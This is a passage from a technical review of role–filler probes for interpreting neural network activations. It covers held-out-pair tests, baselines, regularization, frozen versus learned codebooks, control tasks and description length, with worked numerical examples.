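The products aᵢbⱼ are the entries of the outer product, so the weights P simply describe a linear map applied to a TPR. With two numbers in each vector, three ways to bind them are:

| Binding operation | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise product | a₁b₁ | a₂b₂ |
| Circular convolution | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ | a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ |
| Multiplication of complex numbers | a₁b₁ − a₂b₂ | a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ |

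A reconstruction probe that starts from all four products can produce any of these codes with the right weights in W, so it fits all three equally well. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit but don't consider it a problem for their argument, which concerns only what these operations share. All three combine roles and fillers by multiplication and add the resulting pairs.

A good fit may not even show that the network multiplies roles and fillers. The full-dimensional probe fitted an encoder that gave every role-filler pair an unrelated random vector, which involves no such multiplication.

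Looking at the fitted weights doesn't solve the problem, because a change of coordinates can create or hide structure. Hiratani and Sompolinsky used numerical optimization to find the operation that best recovers one vector of a bound pair from the other. The resulting weights looked random, but transforming them into suitable coordinates revealed a regular pattern of 8 × 8 blocks, which they traced to the octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. This structured operation had an unbinding error of 1/5, compared with 1/2 for circular convolution.

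Restricting the probe could rule out some operations. If a network binds by elementwise multiplication of vectors with 100 entries, its pair vectors span at most 100 dimensions, however many roles and fillers there are. A larger span would rule out that operation, but a span of 100 would not confirm it, because a TPR with ten numbers per role and ten per filler can also span 100 dimensions. Some operations can't be separated this way. For example, circular convolution is the same as elementwise multiplication after a Fourier transform, which is an invertible linear map, so a probe that allows complex numbers and learns its vectors can convert either operation into the other without changing the fit.

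## Held-out pairs, regularization and partly learned codebooks

A good fit doesn't show whether a probe's vectors for "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" follow from a shared rule or are stored separately in a table. Testing on a held-out pair, one left out of the probe's training data, distinguishes the two because only a shared rule determines what the new pair's vector should be.

### How the held-out-pair test works

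McCoy and colleagues run this test on DISCOVER. They remove certain pairs from the probe's training data, then measure substitution accuracy on inputs that contain them. The network itself still trains on those pairs, because the test concerns how its vectors are organized rather than how well it performs on new combinations.

For the letter networks, the held-out pairs are A in first place, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth. The same pairs are also held out when positions are counted from the right, so A is never sixth from last and F is never last. Otherwise the probe would be trained on shorter lists ending in F, which might reveal part of F's vector for the end of a six-letter list. The pairs with B and E are used to choose the training settings, and those with the other four letters are used for the final test.

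Holding out pairs requires stricter control when the inputs are sentences. A researcher might hold out "doctor" as a subject but keep sentences where "doctor" follows a preposition and occupies the same position. If the network stores word order as well as grammar, the probe could learn about the held-out pair from those sentences. McCoy and colleagues therefore use fixed templates, such as "the NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN", in which a word's position determines its grammatical role.

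The test also needs a baseline, because a network can sometimes produce the right output by elimination. Take the list A, M, C, D, Q, W, where the probe has never seen A first, C third or D fourth. If the network has no shared rule, the best the probe can do is to place M, Q and W correctly and convey that A, C and D are somewhere in the list. That leaves three letters for three empty places, which allows 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, only one of them right. With n held-out pairs, the baseline is 1/n!:

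| Held-out pairs in the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 100% | 50% | 17% | 4% | 0.8% |

By this standard, holding out a single pair tests nothing, because elimination always places it correctly, but holding out several at once is a demanding test. The baseline is also generous because it assumes that the probe conveys the identity of every letter, whereas naming n letters at random would succeed with a probability of only 1/26ⁿ.

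A network can beat the baseline without following a complete rule. If the probe recovered only that A and C belong in the first half of the list and D and F in the second, chance accuracy would rise from 1/24 to 1/4. Accuracy close to 100% is much better evidence of a complete rule than accuracy somewhat above the baseline.

### Which networks pass

Eleven of the twelve combinations of letter task and network design clearly beat the baseline on average when the lists contained several held-out pairs. Some stayed near 100% regardless of the number of held-out pairs, while others varied widely across the ten repeat runs. The exception was the ordinary transformer trained on interleaving. Its probe had scored 100% on B and E without any penalty, so settings chosen on those two letters may not have suited the other four.

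The probes of sentence-final and list-final periods also passed in all seven language models at the middle layer. Most other layers gave similar results, but the first layer was sometimes at or below the baseline. With GPT-OSS, the probes clearly beat the baseline on five of the six tasks but failed on arithmetic.

When McCoy and colleagues chose their settings for the arithmetic task, the best probe got 43% right with two held-out pairs, below the 50% baseline. The true baseline is higher than 50% because swapping b and c in a + b × c doesn't change the answer. Guessing would always be right when the two held-out digits are the ones being multiplied, and right about half the time otherwise. If every pair of positions is equally common, guessing would be right about two thirds of the time.

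This may reflect a shortage of data rather than the lack of a rule. The researchers held out 1, 2 and 3 from the first position, 4, 5 and 6 from the second, and 7, 8 and 9 from the third, so only 0, 7, 8 and 9 appeared in both the first and second positions. To work out the vector for 1 in the first position from the vector for 1 in the second, the probe had to learn how the two positions are related from those four digits. In the noun lists, by contrast, 200 of the 300 nouns appeared in all five positions.

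The 1/n! baseline is also too low for the Python task. Each problem defines two lists but uses only one, so a misplaced letter in the other does not affect the result. The low baseline makes little difference here, because the probe scored 100% on the two-pair inputs used to choose its settings.

A probe might also pass by imposing a rule that the network doesn't follow. McCoy and colleagues checked for this with models they had built with known structures. The probe generalized well to held-out pairs when a model combined roles and fillers systematically, and failed when the model did not. This is the most important control for the test because the same method had fitted an encoder that gave every pair an unrelated random vector, when tested on pairs the probe had already seen.

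### A second test with milder conditions

Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on recurrent networks that copied or reversed six numbers. They held out one number in each position, and every test list contained at least one of these number-position pairs. Average substitution accuracy was 94%. The two simplest networks scored 100%, and the lowest score was 82%, for a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network trained to copy.

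These accuracies are less impressive next to the 1/n! baseline, which Zhang and McCoy don't apply. If the lists were otherwise random, about 88% of them contained just one held-out pair, which could be placed correctly by elimination. The baseline for the whole test set would then be about 94%, the same as the average they report.

Their R² values are better evidence. If each position contributes equally to the variation, a probe with no vector for the held-out pair should leave at least a sixth of it unexplained. But average R² fell only from 0.95 on lists of familiar pairs to 0.93 on lists with a held-out pair. It fell from 0.97 to 0.95 for three sentence embedding models, with seven nouns held out as subjects and seven others as objects. These sentences varied only in two nouns and a verb, so missing a whole noun should have lowered R² far more.

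Even a network that passes may not be able to handle new combinations itself. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word. Its vectors roughly satisfy king − man + woman = queen, so they have shared structure. But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, word2vec could not have produced a suitable vector for it. A network may likewise systematically organize the pairs it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

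### Why a frozen orthogonal codebook fails

A frozen codebook of perpendicular vectors fails this test even if the network follows a perfect rule. Suppose that a network's activation has just one entry, and that each letter in a two-letter list adds the following amount to it:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 4 | 2 |
| M | 2 | held out |

Each letter adds half as much in second place as in first, and M adds half as much as Q. If the network follows this rule everywhere, M in second place adds 1.

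A researcher gives Q and M perpendicular vectors of length 1, does the same for the two roles, freezes all four vectors and trains only the map. The dot product of two pair codes is the dot product of their fillers times the dot product of their roles, so the four pair codes are perpendicular to one another. Any output the map gives for the fourth code therefore fits the training data equally well.

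When several maps fit equally well, the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights. Any weight that responds only to the fourth code makes the map larger without improving the fit, so the smallest map sends that code to zero. Gradient descent reaches the same map if it starts from zeros. If it starts from random weights and has no penalty, the output for the fourth code keeps its random starting value. None of these outcomes depends on what the network does with M in second place.

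The constant b doesn't help. When every input fills every role once, b absorbs the average filler in each role, so the probe represents the held-out letter as an average letter. The probe's output doesn't show which letter is missing, although the 1/n! baseline assumes it does. With random hypervectors, which are only nearly perpendicular, the output would be close to zero instead of exactly zero.

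Linear reading probes with frozen codes have the same problem. Training one by least squares amounts to fitting a separate regression for each pair. A held-out pair is absent from every training example, so its regression always predicts zero. A reading probe with a softmax learns to give the pair a low score for the same reason. A fair test would exclude the held-out filler from the choices for that role during training.

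A frozen codebook can do a little better if its vectors overlap. Suppose the fillers are perpendicular but any two role vectors have a cosine of 0.5. If the probe has seen a letter in five other positions, the smallest map predicts one sixth of the sum of those five pair vectors. This prediction indicates that the letter is present but not where it is, which is roughly what the 1/n! baseline assumes.

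Learned vectors can pass the held-out test because different pairs share the same letter and role vectors. If each vector is a single number, the probe could use 2 for Q, 1 for M, 2 for "first" and 1 for "second". Multiplying these reproduces the three known amounts (4 for Q in first place, 2 for Q in second and 2 for M in first) and predicts 1 for M in second place. Any single-number vectors that fit the known amounts must give this same prediction, 2 × 2/4 = 1. If the network actually added 5 for that pair, the probe would still predict 1 and correctly fail the test.

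### What each kind of regularization does

Sharing depends on training using no more dimensions than the network's structure requires. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the vectors few dimensions from the start. But McCoy and colleagues point out that vectors with too few dimensions can't capture the network's structure, and the researcher doesn't know the right number in advance.

Their results show how much the number of dimensions can matter. The period probes for noun lists represented 5 roles in 100 dimensions and 300 nouns in 300 dimensions, enough for a separate vector for every pair. Without a penalty, they scored 0% on lists of five held-out pairs. The GPT-OSS probes for rewriting sentences represented at least 210 roles in 50 dimensions, and they scored 100% with two held-out pairs and no penalty. The models, tasks and numbers of held-out pairs also differ, so this isn't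 a clean comparison, but the results fit the explanation.

Another option is to start with long vectors and add a penalty that leaves some dimensions unused. McCoy and colleagues use the L2,1 norm. Write the filler vectors as the columns of a table, so that each row is one dimension. The norm is the sum of the lengths of the rows. Here are two tables for two fillers:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Sum of squares | L2,1 norm |
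|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension in use | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 25 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Two dimensions in use | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 25 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

An ordinary squared penalty treats the two tables alike, but the L2,1 norm is smaller for the table that uses one dimension. The full loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the norm for the fillers and λ times the norm for the roles. The researchers choose λ by accuracy on a separate set of held-out pairs. On those pairs, the effect ranged from nothing to the difference between failure and success:

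| Network | Held-out pairs per input | No penalty | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 2 | 77% | 98% |
| GRU, interleaving | 2 | 70% | 88% |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 54% | 97% |
| Gemma 3, periods | 5 | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, periods | 5 | 0% | 90% |
| OLMo 2, periods | 5 | 0% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, Python | 2 | 93% | 100% |

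The last column slightly overstates performance because the same pairs were used to choose λ. For the feedforward networks and ordinary transformers that handled letters, accuracy was already 100% without a penalty.

How well the penalty works is a little surprising, because the loss has no term for the size of W. Halving every role and filler vector and multiplying W by four leaves the reconstructions unchanged and halves the penalty. Training could repeat this rescaling indefinitely without eliminating any dimensions, so the benefit must come from the path that training takes. The penalty shrinks short rows as fast as long ones, so dimensions that contribute little to the fit probably reach zero before the rescaling makes the penalty negligible. Limiting the size of W as well would prevent unlimited rescaling.

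Weight decay can work for or against sharing, depending on what the researcher has frozen. In the two-letter example, suppose the role vectors are frozen and perpendicular, and the penalty is light enough to leave the three known amounts almost unchanged:

| Filler vectors | Weight decay applies to | Prediction for M, second |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen and perpendicular | map | 0 |
| Learned, two numbers each | fillers and map | 1 |
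| Learned, but kept perpendicular and of length 1 | map | 0 |

In the first case, the penalty is the sum of the squared amounts in the table. This is 24 if the missing amount is 0 and 25 if it is 1, so the penalty favors 0. In the second case, the smallest penalty for a given table is twice the sum of its singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in the table. This penalty favors 1, because a single pattern then makes up the whole table and the singular values sum to 5, compared with 5.66 if the missing amount is 0.

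This may help explain why Zhang and McCoy did well with long vectors, although they describe no penalty on the number of dimensions. Gradient descent may also favor solutions with few patterns even without a penalty. In one of their probes, many singular values of W were close to zero, so training had left much of the available space unused. Their test was also easier than the one on periods, since most of its inputs probably contained only one held-out pair. Evidently, a probe does not always need short vectors or an L2,1 penalty.

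The third row of the table shows the effect of the strictest orthogonality penalty. Researchers might want such a penalty because orthogonal role vectors make unbinding simple. Applying it only to roles does no harm as long as the fillers can share parts. If it applies to both roles and fillers, the probe behaves like one with a frozen orthogonal codebook and fails for the same reason.

As a compromise between frozen and learned vectors, a researcher could also start from a random codebook, let training change it, and penalize the distance from the starting vectors. But a free map can get around this penalty. If there are more dimensions than fillers, some direction is perpendicular to every starting vector. Training can move each filler by about 0.01 along that direction, and the map can discard everything else and multiply these small changes by 100. The probe then relies entirely on the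 learned changes, even though the codebook still looks random.

Penalizing the map's squared size would discourage this, because weights 100 times as large incur 10,000 times the penalty. In a compressed codebook, the pull has more effect even with an unconstrained map, because the map can't change the linear relations among the vectors, and changing them usually requires moving the vectors a substantial distance.

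### Fixing one half of the codebook

A researcher can freeze the role vectors and learn the filler vectors. If the role vectors are linearly independent, the probe's map amounts to a separate matrix for each role, and multiplying a filler vector by the "subject" matrix gives the pair vector for that filler as a subject. If the filler vectors are also low-dimensional, the probe can learn the vector for "doctor" from sentences where it is the object, and learn the "subject" matrix from other nouns. It can then predict the pair vector for "doctor as subject" without having seen that pair in training.

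This arrangement suits sentences, which have few roles and many words. Freezing the three roles does not worsen the fit, and it leaves no learned role geometry to misread.

The reverse design freezes linearly independent fillers and learns low-dimensional role vectors. The probe can then generalize to held-out pairs only through relations among positions. If the role vector for "second", learned from other letters, lies halfway between those for "first" and "third", the probe can predict Z in second place from Z in the other two. Each filler must therefore occur in several positions. The method is a poor choice for subjects and objects, because predicting one from the other would require roles with a single number each, which would make the vector for "doctor as subject" a multiple of the one for "doctor as object".

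Fixing the color vectors and learning the square vectors suits the Othello probe, which has many squares but only three colors. Freezing the two-dimensional color vectors at almost any values would leave the best fit unchanged, so all the compression is in the square vectors.

Some codebooks look half learned but are effectively frozen. The probes of sentence models described earlier are an example. Soulos and colleagues also froze each model's own word vectors, which had between 25 and 620 numbers, and trained a linear layer of the same size on top. If L is that layer, then

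W((L f) ⊗ r) = W′(f ⊗ r)

for some other matrix W′. A free W can therefore do anything that L does. The extra layer may change how training proceeds, but it doesn't let the probe fit anything new.

Unlike random vectors, these frozen vectors are usually similar for similar words, so the probe can make predictions even for words absent from its training data. Accurate predictions would show that a word's contribution in a given role is a linear function of the word vector the model started with, which is a more specific finding than a learned filler codebook can provide.

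### Learning the role scheme

The Role Learner (ROLE), which Soulos and colleagues first posted in 2019, is a probe with 50 learned role vectors. Its small recurrent network reads the whole input in both directions and gives each word 50 positive weights that add up to 1. The word's role vector is the weighted average of the 50 role vectors, and the rest of the probe works like DISCOVER.

Blended roles are hard to interpret, so three penalties push each word toward a single role. Let a be the weight of one role for one word, and let s be the total weight of one role over all the words in the input:

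R₁ = Σ a(1 − a)  R₂ = −Σ a²  R₃ = Σ (s(1 − s))²

R₁ is zero when every weight is 0 or 1, and a word split equally between two roles adds 0.5 to it. R₂ is also lowest when each word has one role, and R₃ is zero when at most one word uses each role.

Soulos and colleagues found that using both R₁ and R₂ helped. But each word's weights add up to 1, which makes R₁ equal to R₂ plus the number of words, so including both has the same effect as doubling the weight of one of them relative to R₃. They also kept the role vectors at a standard length, which stopped the probe from giving a role a tiny weight and a very long vector.

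The network under study got 98.5% of SCAN commands right. ROLE's substitution accuracy was 94.8% with blended roles. Replacing each blend with its strongest role, without retraining, lowered accuracy to 81.7%. With retraining, single roles reached 92.4%, so most of the drop came from the mismatch between training and testing. The best hand-written scheme, which used neighboring words as roles, reached 44%, and none of the others passed 11%.

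The trained probe used only 16 of its 50 roles. The researchers wrote 47 rules by hand that reproduced its role assignments exactly for 98.7% of commands. One role occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after". Many of the rest marked places such as the last word before "after", which is useful because "twice" and "thrice" always come at the end of a command.

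They then used the roles to edit the network's vectors, for instance to change "jump opposite left" into "jump around left". Their rules give "around" a different role from the one "opposite" had and also change the role of "left", so the edit has to replace the pair vectors for both words. The outputs usually changed as intended, even after several edits in a row.

ROLE had a lower reconstruction error than any hand-written scheme for three of the four sentence models. In most cases, though, the error was of the same order as with a bag of words. The researchers concluded that these results gave no evidence of compositional structure.

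### Why a learned scheme has the most room to invent structure

With a fixed role scheme, each pair must contribute the same vector wherever it occurs, which is the main restriction on what a probe can fit. A learned scheme weakens this restriction because a word's role can depend on the rest of the input, as it does under some of the 47 rules. For example, in a command containing "after", the first word of the second part can receive a different role if that part ends with "around right", so its role carries information about other words.

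In the extreme case, the recurrent network could do the encoding itself and use the roles only to pass on the result. Blended roles make this fairly easy. Each word's weights can convey up to 49 independent numbers, so the weights for an average seven-word command can convey far more numbers than the 100 in the vector that the probe has to reproduce. A good fit with blended roles could therefore come from a network with no role–filler structure.

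Giving each word a single role leaves less room to encode which command it came from, but still more than enough. Choosing one of 50 roles for each of seven words provides about 40 bits, and identifying one of the 20,910 SCAN commands takes about 14. The number of pair vectors limits the probe. With 13 words and 50 roles, there are at most 650, far too few to store an arbitrary vector for each command.

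The results suggest that ROLE didn't use this freedom much on SCAN. Accuracy stayed above 92% with single roles, and the hand-written rules worked equally well on commands the researchers had not used to write them. The successful edits also show that the network responded to individual pairs. But the rules describe one trained probe, so some of them may differ in another run.

Soulos and colleagues don't report a held-out-pair test, and the usual version wouldn't work because a researcher can't hold out a pair before knowing what the roles are. But a researcher could adapt the paper's retraining step by using ROLE to label the data, removing some of the resulting pairs, and training a standard probe on the rest. This would test whether the learned roles combine with fillers by a shared rule, though the labels would still come from a process that had used the network's vectors for the removed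 pairs.

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-written schemes because they thought it would be easier to study how networks represent structure where researchers already had a good idea of what structure to expect. They mention a 2026 method by Huang and Hahn that searches for variable-like subspaces without labels, but leave open whether these subspaces correspond to roles. They expect that extending DISCOVER to more varied text will require a probe that needs less guidance about roles and fillers.

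## How to report what came from the model

A reconstruction can be easier to read than the activation it imitates. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder, using only real vectors, to read sentences from the vectors at their final periods. For complicated sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", it got 71% exactly right from the real vectors at GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from DISCOVER's reconstructions.

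The scoring magnifies the gap, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If errors in a 12-word sentence were independent, 71% of sentences correct would mean that about 3% of words were wrong, and 96% would mean about 0.3%, which is still a large difference.

The decoder reproduces the sentence reliably partly because DISCOVER builds each reconstruction from the correct list of words and positions, which the researchers supply, and not from the activation. If they swapped "runner" and "sailor" in that list, the decoder would presumably produce the swapped sentence just as reliably.

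The probe also averages out most of what is peculiar to any one sentence, because training fits a single vector for "runner" in third place to all the sentences that contain this pair. If the pair occurs in 1,000 sentences and their deviations are unrelated, the averaged deviation is about 32 times smaller than the deviation in the real vector for a typical sentence.

### Two readings of the result

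McCoy and colleagues conclude that the period vectors have a symbolic structure, which the probe realizes precisely and GPT-OSS only imperfectly. They argue that because the decoder learned only from real vectors, the structure it relies on must in some sense be present in those vectors. They count this as evidence for limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice.

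The precision may instead have come from the probe and its word list. A network could add up an unrelated random vector for each role–filler pair and then add noise. A decoder trained on the noisy sums would make some mistakes, and fewer if a researcher removed the noise. So the same improvement could occur in a network with no shared roles or fillers.

On both readings, the periods store word order in a roughly additive form. The readings differ on whether the extra 25 percentage points reflect something in the activations. The most direct test would be to run the probe without the word list. A researcher could unbind the real period vector, clean up the result, build the reconstruction from the recovered words and give that to the decoder. Accuracy well above 71% would show that the activations contain many of the sentences the decoder got wrong. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the word list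 would be the more likely source of the extra points, although a better way of reading the activations might still recover more.

As another test, the researcher could add to each reconstruction the residual (the real vector minus its reconstruction) from a different sentence of the same length. If accuracy fell to about 71%, the residuals would be acting like ordinary noise. If it fell much further, a sentence's own residual must contain information about it that the role scheme misses.

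It is also unclear whether GPT-OSS itself benefits from cleaner vectors. In experiments on six tasks, replacing its vectors with reconstructions barely changed its average accuracy, even on syllogisms, where it had plenty of room to improve. But its syllogism errors may arise in later reasoning, which cleaner vectors wouldn't fix.

The result illustrates McCoy and colleagues' caveat that a successful probe may contain more information than the model does. They suggest removing parts of a probe until any further removal would lower its accuracy, but leave this for future work. The caveat also applies to their layer-by-layer analysis of GPT-OSS, which used the same role scheme for all 25 layers. They think the layers probably encode different information, so some layers may encode only part of what the scheme describes.

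For now, 71% describes what this decoder can read from the model, and 96% describes what it can read from the probe. A paper that reports the 96% figure should give the 71% figure beside it.

### Control tasks

A similar problem arose earlier with ordinary classifiers. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs may only have memorized that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, uses that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

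*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows this recipe for part-of-speech tagging. Such a control might label "walk" a pronoun in every sentence. A probe can memorize that label but can't predict it from grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective on part-of-speech tagging than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. They also found that dropout, a popular form of regularization, often did not improve selectivity.

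*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. But some recent papers shuffle labels one example at a time, which is a much weaker check. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way classification scored 69% to 91% across 13 models with real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones. Each shuffled label is unrelated to any other example, so a probe that relied entirely on memorized words would also have scored 33% with shuffled labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) appropriately uses its shuffled-label control only to rule out label balance and the fitting procedure as explanations.

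Control tasks have problems too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 94% on part-of-speech tagging and 74% on the control, which would make it the least selective probe in the study. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for the control score. The objection is fair because a probe can look up a word's random label only if the activations identify the word.

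Selectivity can also be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports this for two measures of sentence structure at every stage of a model's training. Memorizing a random value for each word was easier than reading the true value, which depends on context. For other tasks in the same paper, the test set contained only word sequences absent from training. The control's R² was below zero on these tasks, so selectivity exceeded the real probe's score.

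The same thing would happen with held-out role–filler pairs. No probe can predict a random label better than chance for a pair it has never seen, so subtracting the control's score would make the result look better without testing anything.

A good control leaves in place the shortcut that a probe might exploit. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) goes so far as to argue that its character-counting probes need no control task, because they cannot succeed by memorizing a label for each word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control instead. Its probes predict success from hidden states, and they could do well just by inferring a state's position and knowing the success rate there. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position,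 so that the success rates stay the same. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5. (The scores are the probability of ranking a success above a failure, so guessing gives 0.5.)

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In its setup, a sender has the activations and the labels, and tries to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations.

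In the online version, the sender divides the labels into chunks. Each label in the first chunk takes log₂ C bits, where C is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that chunk, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both sides then retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until the sender has sent all the labels.

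Here is an invented example with 800 labels and four classes:

| Labels already sent | Labels in this chunk | Bits per label, fast learner | Bits per label, slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | | 330 | 600 |

Both probes predict the last chunk equally well, so a test at the end would not show a difference between them. The probe that learns more slowly needs nearly twice as many bits because it depends more on the labels to find the pattern.

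The method remains in use. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) compares the online code length with the number of bits needed to send every label at the uniform rate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes a variational version, which adds a term for how far the probe's parameters move from a prior distribution.

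Description length suits the comparison between fixed and learned codebooks. A frozen random codebook adds very few bits, since the receiver can regenerate it from a short random seed. A learned codebook has to be learned from the labels, so the early chunks take more bits to encode. If the total is still shorter, the relations the codebook captured among roles and fillers saved more bits than learning them added. This is easiest with reading probes that score pairs. A reconstruction probe predicts continuous vectors, so the researcher would also have to choose a precision and a noise model.

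A short code doesn't show that the information came from the model. In the analogies that Bronzini and colleagues used, naming one of the 2,996 concepts takes about 11.5 bits, so naming the missing word in all 114,099 original texts would take about 1.3 million bits. A table of roughly 1,500 word pairs would take about 17,000 bits and supply nearly all the answers, so a map that memorized the table could achieve a very short code. The researcher still needs a control or a split that withholds pairs.

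### Controls for codebook probes

The Hyperdimensional Probe lacks a control task, but one would be simple to run. The researcher would reassign the currencies among the countries once, so that the answer for Mexico is always "yen", and do the same for the other kinds of analogy. The language model would read the same texts as before, and only the code for the missing word would change. If a newly trained map recovered the reassigned words almost as often as the real ones, the probe's 89% success rate on Llama 3.1 would be weak evidence of what the model knows. If it recovered far fewer, the activations must make the real pairs easier to learn, though possibly by storing related facts rather than the answer itself.

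A reconstruction probe needs a different control because it has no labels to predict. One option is to shuffle the roles separately for each filler and keep the new assignment throughout the data. In the earlier two-letter example, this could swap the amounts that M adds:

| | First | Second | Q divided by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4 | 2 | |
| M, original roles | 2 | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| M, roles swapped | 1 | 2 | 4 and 1 |

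A codebook with one number per vector fits the original roles perfectly, because Q adds twice as much as M in both places, but no such codebook fits once M's roles are swapped. A full-dimensional codebook fits both versions. This control should therefore not affect the best fit of a full-dimensional probe, and a drop in a compressed probe's fit would show that the probe depends on parts shared across fillers. The swap doesn't change the activations, the number of pairs or their frequencies.

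*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also testing findings against networks with random weights, because random weights alone can produce effects that are large compared with chance. It reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy from a BERT language model with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found emotion-related activity in a dead salmon.

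An untrained transformer may be a surprisingly strong baseline for role–filler probes. Each token starts with a vector for its word, and attention layers mix in vectors from earlier tokens. If the random attention weights depend more on position than on content, the final period's vector will be close to a sum of terms, one for each word–position pair. The additive structure could then exist before any training. An additive description of the trained network could still be correct, but training would not have created that structure.

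Synthetic activations, such as the random codes that Lee and colleagues built for Othello boards, show what a probe can find when the vectors for role-filler pairs are added together but share no parts. They would be more convincing if they also matched the real activations in noise and in the relative strength of different pairs.

| Control | What it leaves in place | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
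| Labels shuffled one example at a time | label balance | leaks and errors in the procedure |
| One random partner for each word | activations, and the chance to memorize | whether the map can supply the pairs |
| Roles shuffled separately for each filler | activations, and one code per pair | whether fillers share roles |
| Untrained network | architecture and inputs | whether training produced the structure |
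| Sums of random pair vectors | correlations in the inputs, and additivity | whether the inputs or the probe produced the geometry |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations. That control is useless for a probe with a free linear map, because the map can undo the rotation and reach the same fit.

The paper points out that 20 random controls are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value with B controls is 1/(B + 1). Each control here needs a newly trained probe, so the controls take more compute than the paper's estimate of no more than one pass through the model for several of them. McCoy and colleagues spent a little over 3,000 GPU hours on GPT-OSS, and their main experiment involved 3,750 probes (six tasks, 25 layers, five role schemes and five runs). That is at most about 0.8 GPU hours per probe, so 20 controls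 for one task, layer and role scheme would take around 16 GPU hours. Running the controls for the headline result is therefore practical, although running them for every combination would take a lot of compute.

### Comparing fixed and learned codebooks

To find out what learning the vectors adds, a researcher needs four sets of runs: a fixed and a learned codebook, each trained on the model's activations and on a control. All four should use the same map, dimensions and data split, including any held-out pairs. If the map is linear, the codebook should be compressed, because a full-dimensional codebook has the same best fit whether it is fixed or learned.

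In the chain-of-thought study, each control probe used the penalty chosen for the matching real probe, which keeps their flexibility equal. But that penalty may suit the control poorly and lower its score. Choosing a penalty separately for each of the four sets, with the same number of attempts, would be a useful second check.

Suppose the average scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

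| Trained on | Fixed codebook | Learned codebook | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's activations | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only 0.01 of the 0.09 gain from learning the vectors is specific to the model, because learning them helps almost as much on the control. The top row alone therefore doesn't show that the learned codebook discovered the model's own structure.

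Even this figure of 0.01 is uncertain. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, and each of the four averages comes from five independent runs, its standard error is about 0.009. Reducing that to 0.005 would take 16 runs for each average. The runs should use different random codebooks, starting weights and controls, because a single unusual control could shift the whole comparison. *Refit the Probe* (2026) sets a reasonable standard here, with ten label shuffles across three model seeds. On a task with two equally common answers, its control averages all fell between 49.8% and 50.2%.

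These differences also aren't strictly additive. Learning the codebook cuts the control's error rate from 20% to 12%, a 40% reduction. The same proportional reduction on the model would raise its score from 0.82 to about 0.89. The actual score of 0.91 is nearly 0.02 higher, about twice the gain found by subtraction, and neither calculation is clearly the right one.

Subtraction can also hide a real contribution from the model. A map trained on the control might produce "peso" from memory, while the model's activations supply the same word directly. Both probes are then right, so subtracting their scores cancels out the model's contribution. A small difference therefore means the experiment found little evidence of a contribution from the model, but it doesn't rule out a larger one. It is safest to report all four scores and how much they varied.

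### Matching the claim to the evidence

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between measurement and claim among the main sources of error in interpretability. Its example is treating a linear probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Role–filler probes make several mistakes of this kind easy, because one good score can seem to support claims ranging from the presence of a word to a complete theory of binding.

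Interventions are the best evidence that a model uses a structure, but a flexible enough map can produce the same results even when the model doesn't use it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested whether swapping parts of a network's activations changed its output as a given algorithm predicted. When complex nonlinear maps were used to locate the parts, the match was nearly perfect for every model, including models that could not do the task. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The paper suggests checking whether such maps still work beyond their training data. Researchers who edit pair vectors through a linear map have stronger evidence, and they can strengthen it further by fixing the size of the edit in advance.

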